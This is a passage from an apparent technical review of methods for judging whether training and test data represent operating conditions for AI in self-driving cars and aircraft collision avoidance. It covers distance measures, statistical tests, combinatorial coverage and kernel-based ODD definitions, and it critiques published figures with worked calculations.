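A real log would rarely match a dataset as closely as the reported figures suggest. Even if 1,600 independent drives came from the same distribution as the suite, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.05 between the log and the suite, more than ten times the highest reported value. An assessor who receives a figure of 0.002 for 32 cells and a log of this size should first check whether the log and the dataset share recordings.

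Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, in which the dataset and the estimate of operation come from the same real recordings, but they leave a solution to future work. Suppose a company's test drivers finish at 10 p.m., and the company uses their recordings both to build its dataset and to estimate operating conditions. The dataset and the estimate will agree, but neither will include the roads at 2 a.m. Splitting the recordings randomly in half would not help, since neither half would include driving after 10 p.m. A log from another fleet, or traffic counts by hour, would reveal the gap.

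Outside statistics can serve as the prior mean, and engineers can check them against the log before combining the two. In the four-cell example, the expert expected about three rainy nights in 40 drives, and the log had six. This could easily be chance, because if the true share were 8%, 40 drives would include six or more rainy nights about one time in ten. If a log of 400 drives had 60 rainy nights, the engineers would have to find out which source was wrong, since the formula would otherwise average a good estimate with a bad one.

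### More cells than logged drives

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately kept their example small, and they say that a joint distribution over many attributes is hard to estimate from limited observations. With a log of 1,600 drives, nearly all of the million cells in the earlier ten-attribute example would be empty, and the estimates for those cells would come entirely from the prior.

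All the empty cells together then receive at most $n_0/(n_0+n)$ of the probability, which is 1.2% for $n_0 = 20$ and $n = 1{,}600$ drives. If each of the 1,600 drives had fallen into a different cell, the next drive would almost certainly fall into a new cell too, but the formula would still give this a probability of at most 1.2%. A range of 5 to 20 for $n_0$ may suit 32 cells, but with a million cells it gives unseen conditions far too little probability.

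Stating which attributes depend on each other, as in the Warwick example, reduces the number of unknown frequencies, but the tables of conditional probabilities can still become hard to maintain. Wiesbrock (2026) makes this objection in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, which concerns obstacle detection for automatic trains. If visibility has four values and depends on three other attributes with four values each, its table has 64 rows and needs 192 separate probabilities. Adding a fifth value to one of the three attributes adds another 48. Few experts could estimate all these probabilities, and most logs are too small to supply them.

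Wiesbrock has engineers specify only the marginal distribution of each attribute, which is easier to find out, and describe the dependencies as functions, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then looks for a coupling, a joint distribution that keeps the given marginal distributions, and calculates the conditional tables from it. When the engineers add or merge values, the algorithm recalculates the tables.

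The same marginal distributions usually allow many couplings, as dataset B showed, and the stated function determines which one the model uses. When data are scarce, that function is an expert's judgement, just as a prior mean is. Engineers could vary the function over a plausible range and report the resulting range of distances, as the Warwick method does for $n_0$.

### OASISS, a framework for judging whole datasets

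The interval method builds on OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems), a broader framework from the same research group. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes OASISS as joint work with Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology. WMG, the university's engineering department, presented the framework to regulators in the UN working party on automated vehicles, and the meeting record lists WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

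OASISS has three steps. Assessors first check completeness, including conditions outside the ODD that the vehicle may still encounter. The university gives the example of a vehicle that is not designed for snow but will drive in London, where its data should include snow because it occasionally snows there. The second step compares frequencies, such as the amount of rain in the dataset and in the area of deployment. In the third, the acceptability argument, developers justify any requirement they have not met and explain why the system is still safe.

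The interval method cannot replace the first step, as the snow example shows. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare data only with conditions inside the ODD, so they would leave snow out. But a vehicle that must stop or hand over control when snow starts has to recognise snow, and developers need snowy recordings to test whether it does.

*OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, from MATT3R, a company that sells driving data, gives more detail on the scoring. It describes completeness as a yes-or-no score for each required scenario, value and "micro-parameter", a detail that an ODD usually omits, such as how reflective a pedestrian's clothing is or how worn the lane markings are. A weakness of this score is that a single pedestrian in dark clothing is enough for a "yes". For representativeness, the framework groups continuous variables into bins and calculates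 how far the data diverge from the target distribution, including for combinations of conditions that experienced drivers help to identify.

The University of Warwick also says that the framework will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough for the real world. The first two steps cannot determine this because they examine the data, not the system's performance. The judgement therefore depends largely on the acceptability argument, which is harder to make when the distance is an interval. In the four-cell example, the distance lies between 0.25 and 0.27, so a developer with a limit of 0.26 could not tell whether the distance is within it. The developer would have to collect more operating data or explain why a distance of 0.27 does no harm.

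## Aircraft collision avoidance: testing one parameter at a time

Aircraft collision avoidance systems take in a few numbers, called state variables, rather than images. From variables such as the distance to another aircraft and the difference in altitude, they advise the pilot to climb, descend or turn. Their developers still have to show that the data match operating conditions. The most complete published figures on how to do this, including limits on how far a dataset may differ from its target, come from two such systems.

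Aviation regulators may also approve such systems before camera-based ones. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, recommends starting with networks that have a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Engineers can test some of these networks across the whole range of inputs at high resolution. Cofer does not expect complex networks, such as vision networks, to meet the objectives for critical functions yet.

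### A pass or fail verdict on flight data

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried out statistical tests of representativeness in a joint project on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. They published their report in April 2023, according to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. Their example is a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in ground maintenance.

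The ODD for this network prescribes a Gaussian (normal) distribution for the time an aircraft spends in each flight regime, such as climb or cruise. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ForMuLA engineers compared the recorded durations with these targets. The engineers mainly used the chi-squared test, along with three others. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Lilliefors test adapts it to a normal distribution whose mean and spread are estimated from the data, and the Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to the tails.

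Each test produces a p-value, the probability that a random sample from the target distribution would deviate from it at least as much as the data do. If the p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the data fail. The ForMuLA engineers found that data could fail even when their histogram looked like the target. A different significance level could reverse the result, but the engineers would have had to justify the new level. Their dataset was also small, which left some bins with few or no expected examples and made the chi-squared test less reliable.

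A pass is weak evidence too, because a small dataset passes easily. Dataset A in the worked example would pass the chi-squared test with 41 images and fail with 42, even if its proportions stayed the same. The test shows whether there are enough data to detect a difference, but an assurance case must establish how large the difference is.

The ForMuLA engineers plotted combinations of mission pattern and operating environment and judged by eye whether each had enough examples, as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. They did not calculate a figure for completeness.

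### Two simulated systems with 1.97 million rows each

In their study of representativeness published in August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) looked for a measure that remains useful for large datasets. They examined two neural networks that are simplified versions of ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems. The vertical system, VCAS, advises the pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The horizontal system, HCAS, advises the pilot to turn.

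| System | Parameter | Range in the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Relative altitude | −2,800 to 2,800 ft |
| VCAS | Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min |
| VCAS | Intruder's vertical rate | 0 |
| VCAS | Time to closest approach | 0 to 40 s |
| HCAS | Distance to intruder | 0 to 56,000 ft |
| HCAS | Bearing of intruder | −180° to 180° |
| HCAS | Relative heading | −180° to 180° |
| HCAS | Own speed | 865 ft/s |
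| HCAS | Intruder's speed | 845 to 868 ft/s |
| HCAS | Time to closest approach | 0 to 55 s |

The data came from earlier flight simulator experiments. A program generated random encounters that began about 55 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and at about 30 seconds the simulated aircraft automatically followed the system's advice. Stefani and colleagues extracted 1.97 million rows of state variables for each system. They stress that the experiments were not designed to cover the ODD, so a poor score is not a criticism of the original work.

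Each row records one moment of an encounter, so rows from the same encounter are not independent. The times to closest approach in the VCAS data span about 150 seconds. If each encounter lasted that long and the simulator saved ten rows a second (an assumed rate), the 1.97 million rows would come from only about 1,300 encounters. An intruder flying at constant speed would add 1,500 rows with the same speed.

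### An order of preference for target distributions

Stefani and colleagues propose a procedure for finding the target distribution of each parameter. Engineers use representative data from real operation or, if they have none, from a representative simulation. Without either, they look for a statistical assumption with a physical justification, such as a uniform or normal distribution. If they can't find one, they use expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the parameter remains undefined until someone investigates it further. The engineers record where each target came from and why they chose it.

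The order is sensible, but it includes no check on the quality of a source. Real data from one airline's routes may be less suitable than a well-founded assumption, and engineers who stop at the first available source would never compare the two.

For the case study, Stefani and colleagues used assumptions and expert knowledge because collecting operational data or running new simulations takes time. They assumed normal distributions for relative altitude and own vertical rate, and uniform distributions for everything else they tested. All the scores below therefore measure how far the simulated data are from these assumed distributions.

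### Why chi-squared rejects a good match

To find out why the chi-squared test gave no useful results, Stefani and colleagues applied it to the time to closest approach in VCAS. This time decreases at a steady rate during each encounter, so its distribution is almost uniform and should pass the test. It failed for every number of bins they tried, with p-values many orders of magnitude below 5% that fell further as they added bins.

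The size of the dataset explains most of this. With 100 bins, data fail at the 5% level when chi-squared exceeds 123. With 1.97 million rows, a mismatch small enough to fix by replacing 0.4% of the rows can reach that value. Dependence between rows makes failure even more likely.

Stefani and colleagues therefore use an effect size, which measures how large a difference is and not whether chance could explain it. Cramér's V removes the growth with sample size by dividing chi-squared by the number of rows:

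$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(q_k - p_k)^2}{p_k}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of bin $k$ in the target and $q_k$ is its share in the data. In this form, V is the same as Cohen's w. It is zero for a perfect match, but its maximum depends on the bins. *Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum* (Ben-Shachar, Patil and colleagues, 2023), a review of such measures, shows that the maximum is 1 only for two equally likely bins. For 100 equally likely bins, it is $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95.

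Small datasets still raise V, because chance makes the counts uneven. A random sample of 1,000 independent rows from exactly the right distribution would score about 0.31 on 100 bins, and 10,000 rows would score about 0.10. Engineers with little data should report a confidence interval along with V or use fewer bins. Ben-Shachar and colleagues provide free software that calculates these intervals.

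### Thresholds borrowed from other fields

EASA sets no limits for these measures, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own "guidance values", which are stricter for parameters that matter more to safety.

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Generally acceptable with a rationale |
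| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Mitigation or targeted sampling recommended |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Weakened argument for coverage |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | Claim of representativeness at risk |

The limits for KL divergence come from common statistical interpretations of such measures. Those for V go back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a w of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large in behavioural research. Neither set is related to collision risk, so a mismatch that Cohen would call small could be dangerous if it concerned the last ten seconds before closest approach.

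The limits for KL divergence and V also correspond to different degrees of mismatch. When two distributions are close, the KL divergence is roughly $V^2/2$, so a V of 0.40, where "fail" starts, corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.08, which counts as "good". Dataset A in the worked example has a KL divergence of 0.17 and a V of 0.43, so it would be rated "moderate" by KL divergence but "fail" by V. If engineers calculate V with the formula above, requiring a dataset to pass both measures is in most cases the same as applying only the limits for V.

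### Scores for eight parameters

| System | Parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| VCAS | Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| VCAS | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS | Distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
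| HCAS | Bearing of intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| HCAS | Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| HCAS | Intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| HCAS | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The relative altitude values span 93% of the ODD's range and fill almost 90% of the bins, but their distribution doesn't match the target, which is assumed to be normal. Most of the values lie within 500 ft of zero, while the target extends across the whole range. Most of the KL divergence comes from altitude differences between a few hundred and about 2,000 ft, where matching the target would take much more data.

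Stefani and colleagues list 100 bins for every parameter except the intruder's speed, which has 20. With 100 bins, the share filled must be a whole percentage, so 89.65% is impossible. The two incomplete HCAS figures would fit 170 bins, with 169 filled in one case and 162 in the other. The number of bins affects V, as the next calculations show.

### The disagreement between KL divergence and V

Three parameters fail on KL divergence but are good or moderate on V. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to the empty bins, to which KL divergence is especially sensitive, and conclude that the measures complement each other. The published figures suggest a different explanation, an error in V. The calculations that follow are not in the paper.

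The total variation distance can never be more than half of V. This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \sqrt{p_k}\,\frac{|q_k - p_k|}{\sqrt{p_k}} \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_k p_k}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(q_k-p_k)^2}{p_k}} = \frac{V}{2}$$

If V were 0.17 for relative altitude, the distance would be at most 0.084, and replacing 8.4% of the rows would make the data match the target exactly. This contradicts the mismatch Stefani and colleagues describe. Suppose 90% of the rows lie within 500 ft of zero, and the ODD limits are three standard deviations from the centre of the target. Only 41% of the target would then lie within 500 ft of zero, so the distance would be at least 0.49.

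The time to closest approach in VCAS shows the same problem in the opposite direction. A V of 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows give a chi-squared statistic of about 3, far below the threshold of 123. The parameter would therefore pass the test easily, yet the test was abandoned because this parameter failed it.

In their discussion, Stefani and colleagues say that V divides chi-squared by the sample size "and the degrees of freedom", which are the number of bins minus one. Their printed formula does not divide by the degrees of freedom. If their program did, the values in the table are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{99}$ for 100 bins. Undoing that division raises the chi-squared statistic for the time to closest approach from 3 to about 330, which fails the test, as reported. It also raises V for relative altitude to 1.67, which allows a distance of up to 0.84 and no longer conflicts with the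 description.

The KL divergences offer another check, since they should be about $V^2/2$ where the match is close. For distance to the intruder and time to closest approach in HCAS, they are 105 and 106 times that value, close to the factor of 99 that the extra division would produce. The other two well-matched parameters fit this explanation less well. For time to closest approach in VCAS, the ratio is about 240, although rounding makes this uncertain. For the intruder's speed, it is 218, but with 20 bins the extra division should produce a ratio of 19. The extra division therefore probably caused most of the discrepancy, but there may be another error.

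| Parameter | V as published | V without the extra division |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 0.17 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| Own vertical rate | 0.24 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
| Bearing of intruder | 0.28 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| Relative heading | 0.56 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |
| Distance to intruder | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |

The other three parameters remain excellent. All four that fail on KL divergence now also fail on V, so the earlier disagreement between the two measures is gone. The only new disagreement is about distance to the intruder, and it comes from the stricter limits for V.

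For a uniform target, dividing by the degrees of freedom gives a valid measure, which Ben-Shachar and colleagues call Fei. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when every row falls in the same bin. For other targets, Fei divides by a different number, which depends on the least likely bin. But Cohen's thresholds do not apply to Fei. A Fei of 0.40 would mean that the data were heavily concentrated in a few bins, whereas a V of 0.40 is low on a scale that runs to 9.95.

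The extra division also makes the match look better when the bins are finer. For a smooth mismatch, chi-squared divided by the number of rows hardly changes once the bins are narrow, so going from 100 to 1,000 bins would reduce the published value for relative altitude from 0.17 to about 0.05. Its rating would improve from good to excellent with no change in the data.

### Empty bins and the rule that every bin must be filled

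Empty bins don't explain the bearing's high KL divergence either. To keep the divergence finite, Stefani and colleagues treat each empty bin as if it held one millionth of the data. An empty bin with 1% of the target then adds $0.01 \times \ln(0.01/0.000001)$, or 0.092. Only 0.6% of the bearing bins are empty, so they add about 0.05 to a total of 1.12. The rest comes from bins that contain data in the wrong proportions. For relative heading, 4.7% of the bins are empty, and these empty bins add about 0.43 to a total of 1.16.

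The choice of one millionth matters most for the heading, where using one billionth instead would raise the divergence from 1.16 to about 1.49. One millionth of 1.97 million rows is about two rows, so a bin with one row counts as emptier than a bin with none. Adding one row to an empty bin would therefore slightly worsen the score.

Stefani and colleagues avoid such problems by requiring every bin to contain at least one row before the distances count. They fix the number of bins beforehand so that nobody can merge bins to pass. Relative altitude, own vertical rate, bearing and relative heading do not meet this requirement, so the engineers would have to add data before assessing them further. The other four parameters meet it and also match their targets on both measures as published.

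The rule is a useful check of completeness, but it can reject a representative dataset. Suppose relative altitude in real encounters followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 ft. Even 1.97 million independent rows drawn from that distribution would leave nearly all the bins beyond about 1,600 ft empty, and those bins are more than two fifths of the total. To meet the rule, engineers would have to add encounters that almost never happen. Adding them may be worthwhile for testing how the system behaves in such encounters, but they belong to the completeness argument and should not count as evidence that the data match operating conditions.

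One row per bin is also a weak requirement. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that meeting it does not make the estimated frequencies reliable, and they propose deriving a minimum number of rows from a statistical power analysis, which calculates how much data a test needs to detect a given difference. Counting encounters instead of rows would improve the requirement further, since a single climb can pass through many altitude bins.

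### Targets that follow from the recording, and targets that do not fit the aircraft

The best scores in the study provide little information about operating conditions. Stefani and colleagues justify the uniform target for time to closest approach by noting that the time decreases steadily and the simulator records at a fixed rate. Any set of straight encounters recorded this way would match the target, wherever the aircraft met. The score of 0.0002 confirms that the recording worked as expected.

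The choice of target may explain some of the poor scores. When two aircraft fly straight at the same speed on a collision course, the bearing from each to the other is 90° minus half the angle between their headings, so each is ahead of the other's wings. The HCAS ODD allows almost no difference in speed. An intruder at its maximum of 868 ft/s would gain only 165 ft in 55 seconds on an aircraft flying at 865 ft/s. Yet a uniform target for bearing puts half of the intruders behind the wings. Some rows should have the intruder there, for example after the aircraft have passed each other, but a dataset that matched this target would contain many encounters with little risk of collision.

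The vertical rate has a similar problem. Stefani and colleagues chose a normal distribution because aircraft usually climb or descend at moderate rates. In the simulations, however, VCAS orders the aircraft to climb or descend at particular rates about 30 seconds before closest approach, so its inputs cluster around those rates. A target based on ordinary flight is suitable for the period before the first advice, but engineers would need another for the period after it.

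Stefani and colleagues concede that the poor score for relative altitude is partly due to the broad normal distribution, since realistic encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude. They recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from operational surveillance data, such as radar tracks. This would probably improve the altitude score without any new simulations, but it could worsen the scores for other parameters, for instance if real intruders approach at speeds the simulations never included.

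The limits of the ODD are also assumptions. In the paper on completeness, Stefani and colleagues set relative altitude to range from −1,500 to 1,500 ft, about half the range in the August study, and time to closest approach from 0 to 60 seconds instead of 40. The narrower altitude range excludes the outer parts of the target, where the data are sparse. The intruder's speed can vary by only 23 ft/s within the ODD, while the recorded speeds span almost five times that range. The excellent score applies only to rows inside the limits, so it provides no evidence about an intruder flying at half the speed, such as a small propeller aircraft.

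Better targets for each parameter would still not test the relations between parameters. Dataset B in the worked example has no rainy nights, but if tested one parameter at a time, it would fill every bin and score zero on both measures. In the August study of the VCAS data, relative altitude and time to closest approach each fill at least 89% of their bins, but when Stefani and colleagues combined these two parameters with own vertical rate, only 3.36% of the combinations contained any data.

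## Combinations of conditions: pairwise coverage and density estimates

With only three parameters, the VCAS data left almost 97% of the combinations empty, and most perception systems have more than three attributes. The earlier example of ten attributes with four values each has over a million cells but only 720 pairs of values, because there are 45 ways to choose two attributes and 16 combinations of values for each. In combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, engineers aim to cover every pair of values, or every group of three or four, and accept that most cells will stay empty.

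### Counting pairs instead of cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number of pairs grows roughly with its square.

| Attributes with four values each | Pairs of values | Groups of three | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 640 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 720 | 7,680 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 3,040 | 72,960 | 1.1 trillion |

One image covers many pairs at once. With ten attributes, each image shows one value of each attribute and therefore contains 45 pairs.

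Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $U^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of $t$ values and $D^t$ the set of those that occur in the data. For pairwise coverage, $t = 2$. Dataset B in the worked example has 100% coverage for $t = 1$ but 75% for $t = 2$, since rainy nights are missing.

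The argument for stopping at small values of $t$ comes from studies of conventional software, which found that many errors in spacecraft and medical programs depend on a single input or on two inputs together. In a hand-written program, a fault is often in a branch that a few input values trigger. A neural network has no such branches, so the finding may not apply to neural networks.

### The Bosch study of pedestrian scenes

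In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied the method to camera data at Bosch. Their first example is a child who walks into the road at a junction in front of an approaching car. Ten attributes describe the scene, including time of day, street condition, rain, shadows, and the pedestrian's pose and contrast with the background. Their values form 11,520 combinations and 323 pairs.

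Engineers exclude impossible combinations by writing constraints. In the example, a wet or icy street always reflects light, so the pairs "wet, no reflection" and "icy, no reflection" are invalid. Excluding them removes 2,304 combinations and leaves 321 pairs. PICT, an open-source program, then found 21 tests that cover all 321 pairs. At least 20 tests are needed, because the two attributes with the most values have 20 combinations between them and each test can cover only one.

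A wrong constraint can hide a gap. A wet street under a dull sky may show no visible reflection, but once the engineers exclude that pair, no coverage figure will reveal that it is missing. (Gladisch and colleagues use this constraint only as an illustration.)

Covering larger groups takes many more tests.

| Values per group | Valid groups | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
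| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

The paper also gives 9,866 as the number of groups of three in a smaller example with six attributes, but the correct number there is 1,883.

Gladisch and colleagues compared these tests with random ones. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually missed none. The same number of samples from ordinary driving would miss many more pairs, because icy roads are much rarer than dry ones in practice, while the experiment drew tests at random from the model's combinations and made the two equally likely. If a pair occurs in one image in a thousand, a dataset needs about 3,000 independent images to have a 95% chance of including it.

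Pairwise coverage also helps when engineers add an attribute late. A model of roads and lanes with 15 attributes has 1.8 trillion combinations, but 420 tests cover every pair of attribute values. Adding road friction, which has four values, quadruples the number of combinations. If all the earlier tests had normal friction, 63 more tests would restore full pairwise coverage.

The study's figures for the public datasets Cityscapes and A2D2 (which the paper calls AEV) mean less than they seem to, because the datasets lacked detailed records of weather and light. Gladisch and colleagues instead checked which pairs of object labels appear together in an image, or one without the other.

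| Data | Images | Labels | Pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

About 229 pairs are missing from the Cityscapes training images. Three labels have the same value in every image, because the recording car itself and the border outside the labelled region are always present and the licence plate label never is. By calculation, they account for 195 of the missing pairs, and coverage without them would be about 98%. Collecting more street scenes would not fill those 195 pairs. Coverage, with or without the three labels, does not measure whether Cityscapes contains rain or darkness.

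### A failure that needs three conditions

A dataset can contain every pair of values and still lack a dangerous combination of three. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech point out that accidents often involve several conditions at once. Their example is a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. The following four images contain all 12 pairs of values for vehicle, colour and sky.

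| Image | Vehicle | Colour | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Dark | Dull |
| 2 | Car | White | Bright |
| 3 | Truck | Dark | Bright |
| 4 | Truck | White | Dull |

None of the four tests shows a white truck against a bright sky, so a detector could pass them all and still miss that truck every time. Covering groups of three conditions would reveal this failure but could still miss one that needs four. Engineers therefore need a reason for the group size $t$ they choose, such as an analysis of which attributes are likely to act together, and they can use a higher $t$ for those attributes alone.

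### Every combination in a collision avoidance system

In the April 2026 paper on completeness, Stefani and colleagues require every combination to contain data. This is stricter than the check of all pairs that EASA suggests under objective LM-16. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they first merge related parameters where possible, then work out which parameters depend on each other, exclude irrelevant combinations, and finally divide the remaining ranges into bins.

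For VCAS, the full set has 55,296,000 combinations: 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach, and nine possible values for the previous advice. Stefani and colleagues achieved most of the reduction by treating the intruder as flying level and putting all previous advice in one bin, which left 192,000 combinations. A single row now counts as coverage for all nine values of the previous advice, even though this is an input to the system and the same encounter can lead to different advice depending on what the pilot heard a second earlier.

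Two rules based on the aircraft's motion then reduced the number to 76,416. The first excludes altitude differences too large to close in time. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s, and the paper counts a vertical gap below 100 ft as a near collision. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest relevant difference in feet is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

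At 10 seconds, for example, differences above 633 ft drop out. This rule is cautious, because it assumes the fastest possible approach.

The second rule excludes every encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, including some that are relevant to safety, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, an aircraft that is 40 ft below the intruder and descending at 300 ft/min five seconds before closest approach will pass 65 ft below it, inside the 100 ft limit. The rule also excludes encounters in which bad advice would cause the danger, such as telling a climbing aircraft to descend towards the intruder. Applying the first rule's test to the predicted gap would keep the first kind of encounter, and testing all the advice the system could give would keep the second.

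After these exclusions, the data cover 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. Before the exclusions, they covered 6,455 of 192,000, so more than two thirds of the covered combinations were excluded. The program lists the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. They would need far fewer than 74,415 simulations, because an encounter enters a new time bin every second and so can cover several combinations.

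The rules work because a physical formula relates altitude to time, but no such formula exists for attributes like fog and traffic density. For these, Stefani and colleagues suggest estimating the joint distribution and dropping combinations with negligible probability, if the certification authority agrees. They also acknowledge that covering a combination only means it has been tried, and that the system may still give wrong advice for it.

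### Combinations in operation that are missing from training

Comparing two datasets directly avoids the need to list all valid combinations. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, which Cody and colleagues also use. It equals

$$1 - \frac{|T^t \cap S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

where $T^t$ and $S^t$ are the sets of combinations of $t$ values in the target data and in the source data. The result is the share of the target's combinations that never occur in the source. For pairs, if the target data contain all four driving conditions and the source is dataset B, the value is 25%. In the other direction it is zero, so the order matters, as it does for KL divergence.

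To check whether the measure predicts errors, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in another network's map of similar-looking images. An image counts as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values occur in the upright digits.

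| Rotation | Accuracy | Rotated pairs missing from upright data | Upright pairs missing from rotated data | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

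Uncovered images are clearly harder, so the measure can pick out difficult test cases. But it is a poor warning here of low performance in operation. The share of rotated pairs missing from training stays between 5 and 10% while accuracy falls sharply. Only the reverse, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rises steadily. At 90°, more than two thirds of the images are covered, and the network still gets four out of five of those wrong.

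The choice of attributes matters as much as the measure. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the map region, the only attribute that changes much when a digit rotates. Similarly, a road dataset's coverage of weather and time of day would not correlate with the detector's errors if a dirty lens caused them.

Li and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between coverage of a network's neurons and its errors on natural images. Cody and colleagues present their results as a refutation, but their experiment measured coverage of data attributes, so both findings can be true.

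The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find aircraft in about 22,000 images from Southern California. Its performance dropped significantly on images from Northern California. NIST (2021) describes its coverage difference measures as research tools and leaves open which will prove useful for assurance.

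All these measures show only whether a combination occurs, not how often. Dataset A has full pairwise coverage, although rainy nights are eight times rarer in it than in operation. NIST researchers later extended the measures to count how often combinations occur, according to Executive Gov. Another remedy is to require a minimum count per pair. Getting 299 independent examples of each of the 720 pairs takes at least 4,784 images, because any two attributes have 16 combinations and each image shows only one of them. The same minimum for every cell would take 313 million images.

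### An ODD drawn around the recorded data

Coverage can also be described without bins. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points, but it also encloses any holes between them. Placing a sphere around each point can give a coverage above 100% because the spheres can overlap. In their review of coverage measures, Stefani and colleagues report that kernel density estimation can locate sparse regions. De Gelder and colleagues used this method to generate braking scenarios.

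A proposal first published in January 2026 goes further and uses kernels to define the ODD itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded states that belong in the ODD and, if available, others that do not. They set some of the first group aside, remove duplicates from the rest, and place a bell-shaped curve on each remaining point $\mathbf{x}_i$:

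$$\alpha_i(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right)$$

The widths $w_{ik}$ depend on the distance to the nearest neighbouring point, so isolated points get narrower curves. The curves combine into a single score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(\mathbf{x}) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Two points that each contribute 0.5 give an affinity of 0.75. If a state known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the algorithm repeatedly narrows the curve that contributes most to its score. Finally, the states set aside at the start determine the threshold. With a limit of 10%, at most one in ten future states of the same kind should be wrongly classified as outside the ODD.

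Because the algorithm removes duplicates, a state recorded once affects the ODD as much as one recorded a thousand times. The affinity is therefore not a probability, and the ODD can't be used as a target distribution.

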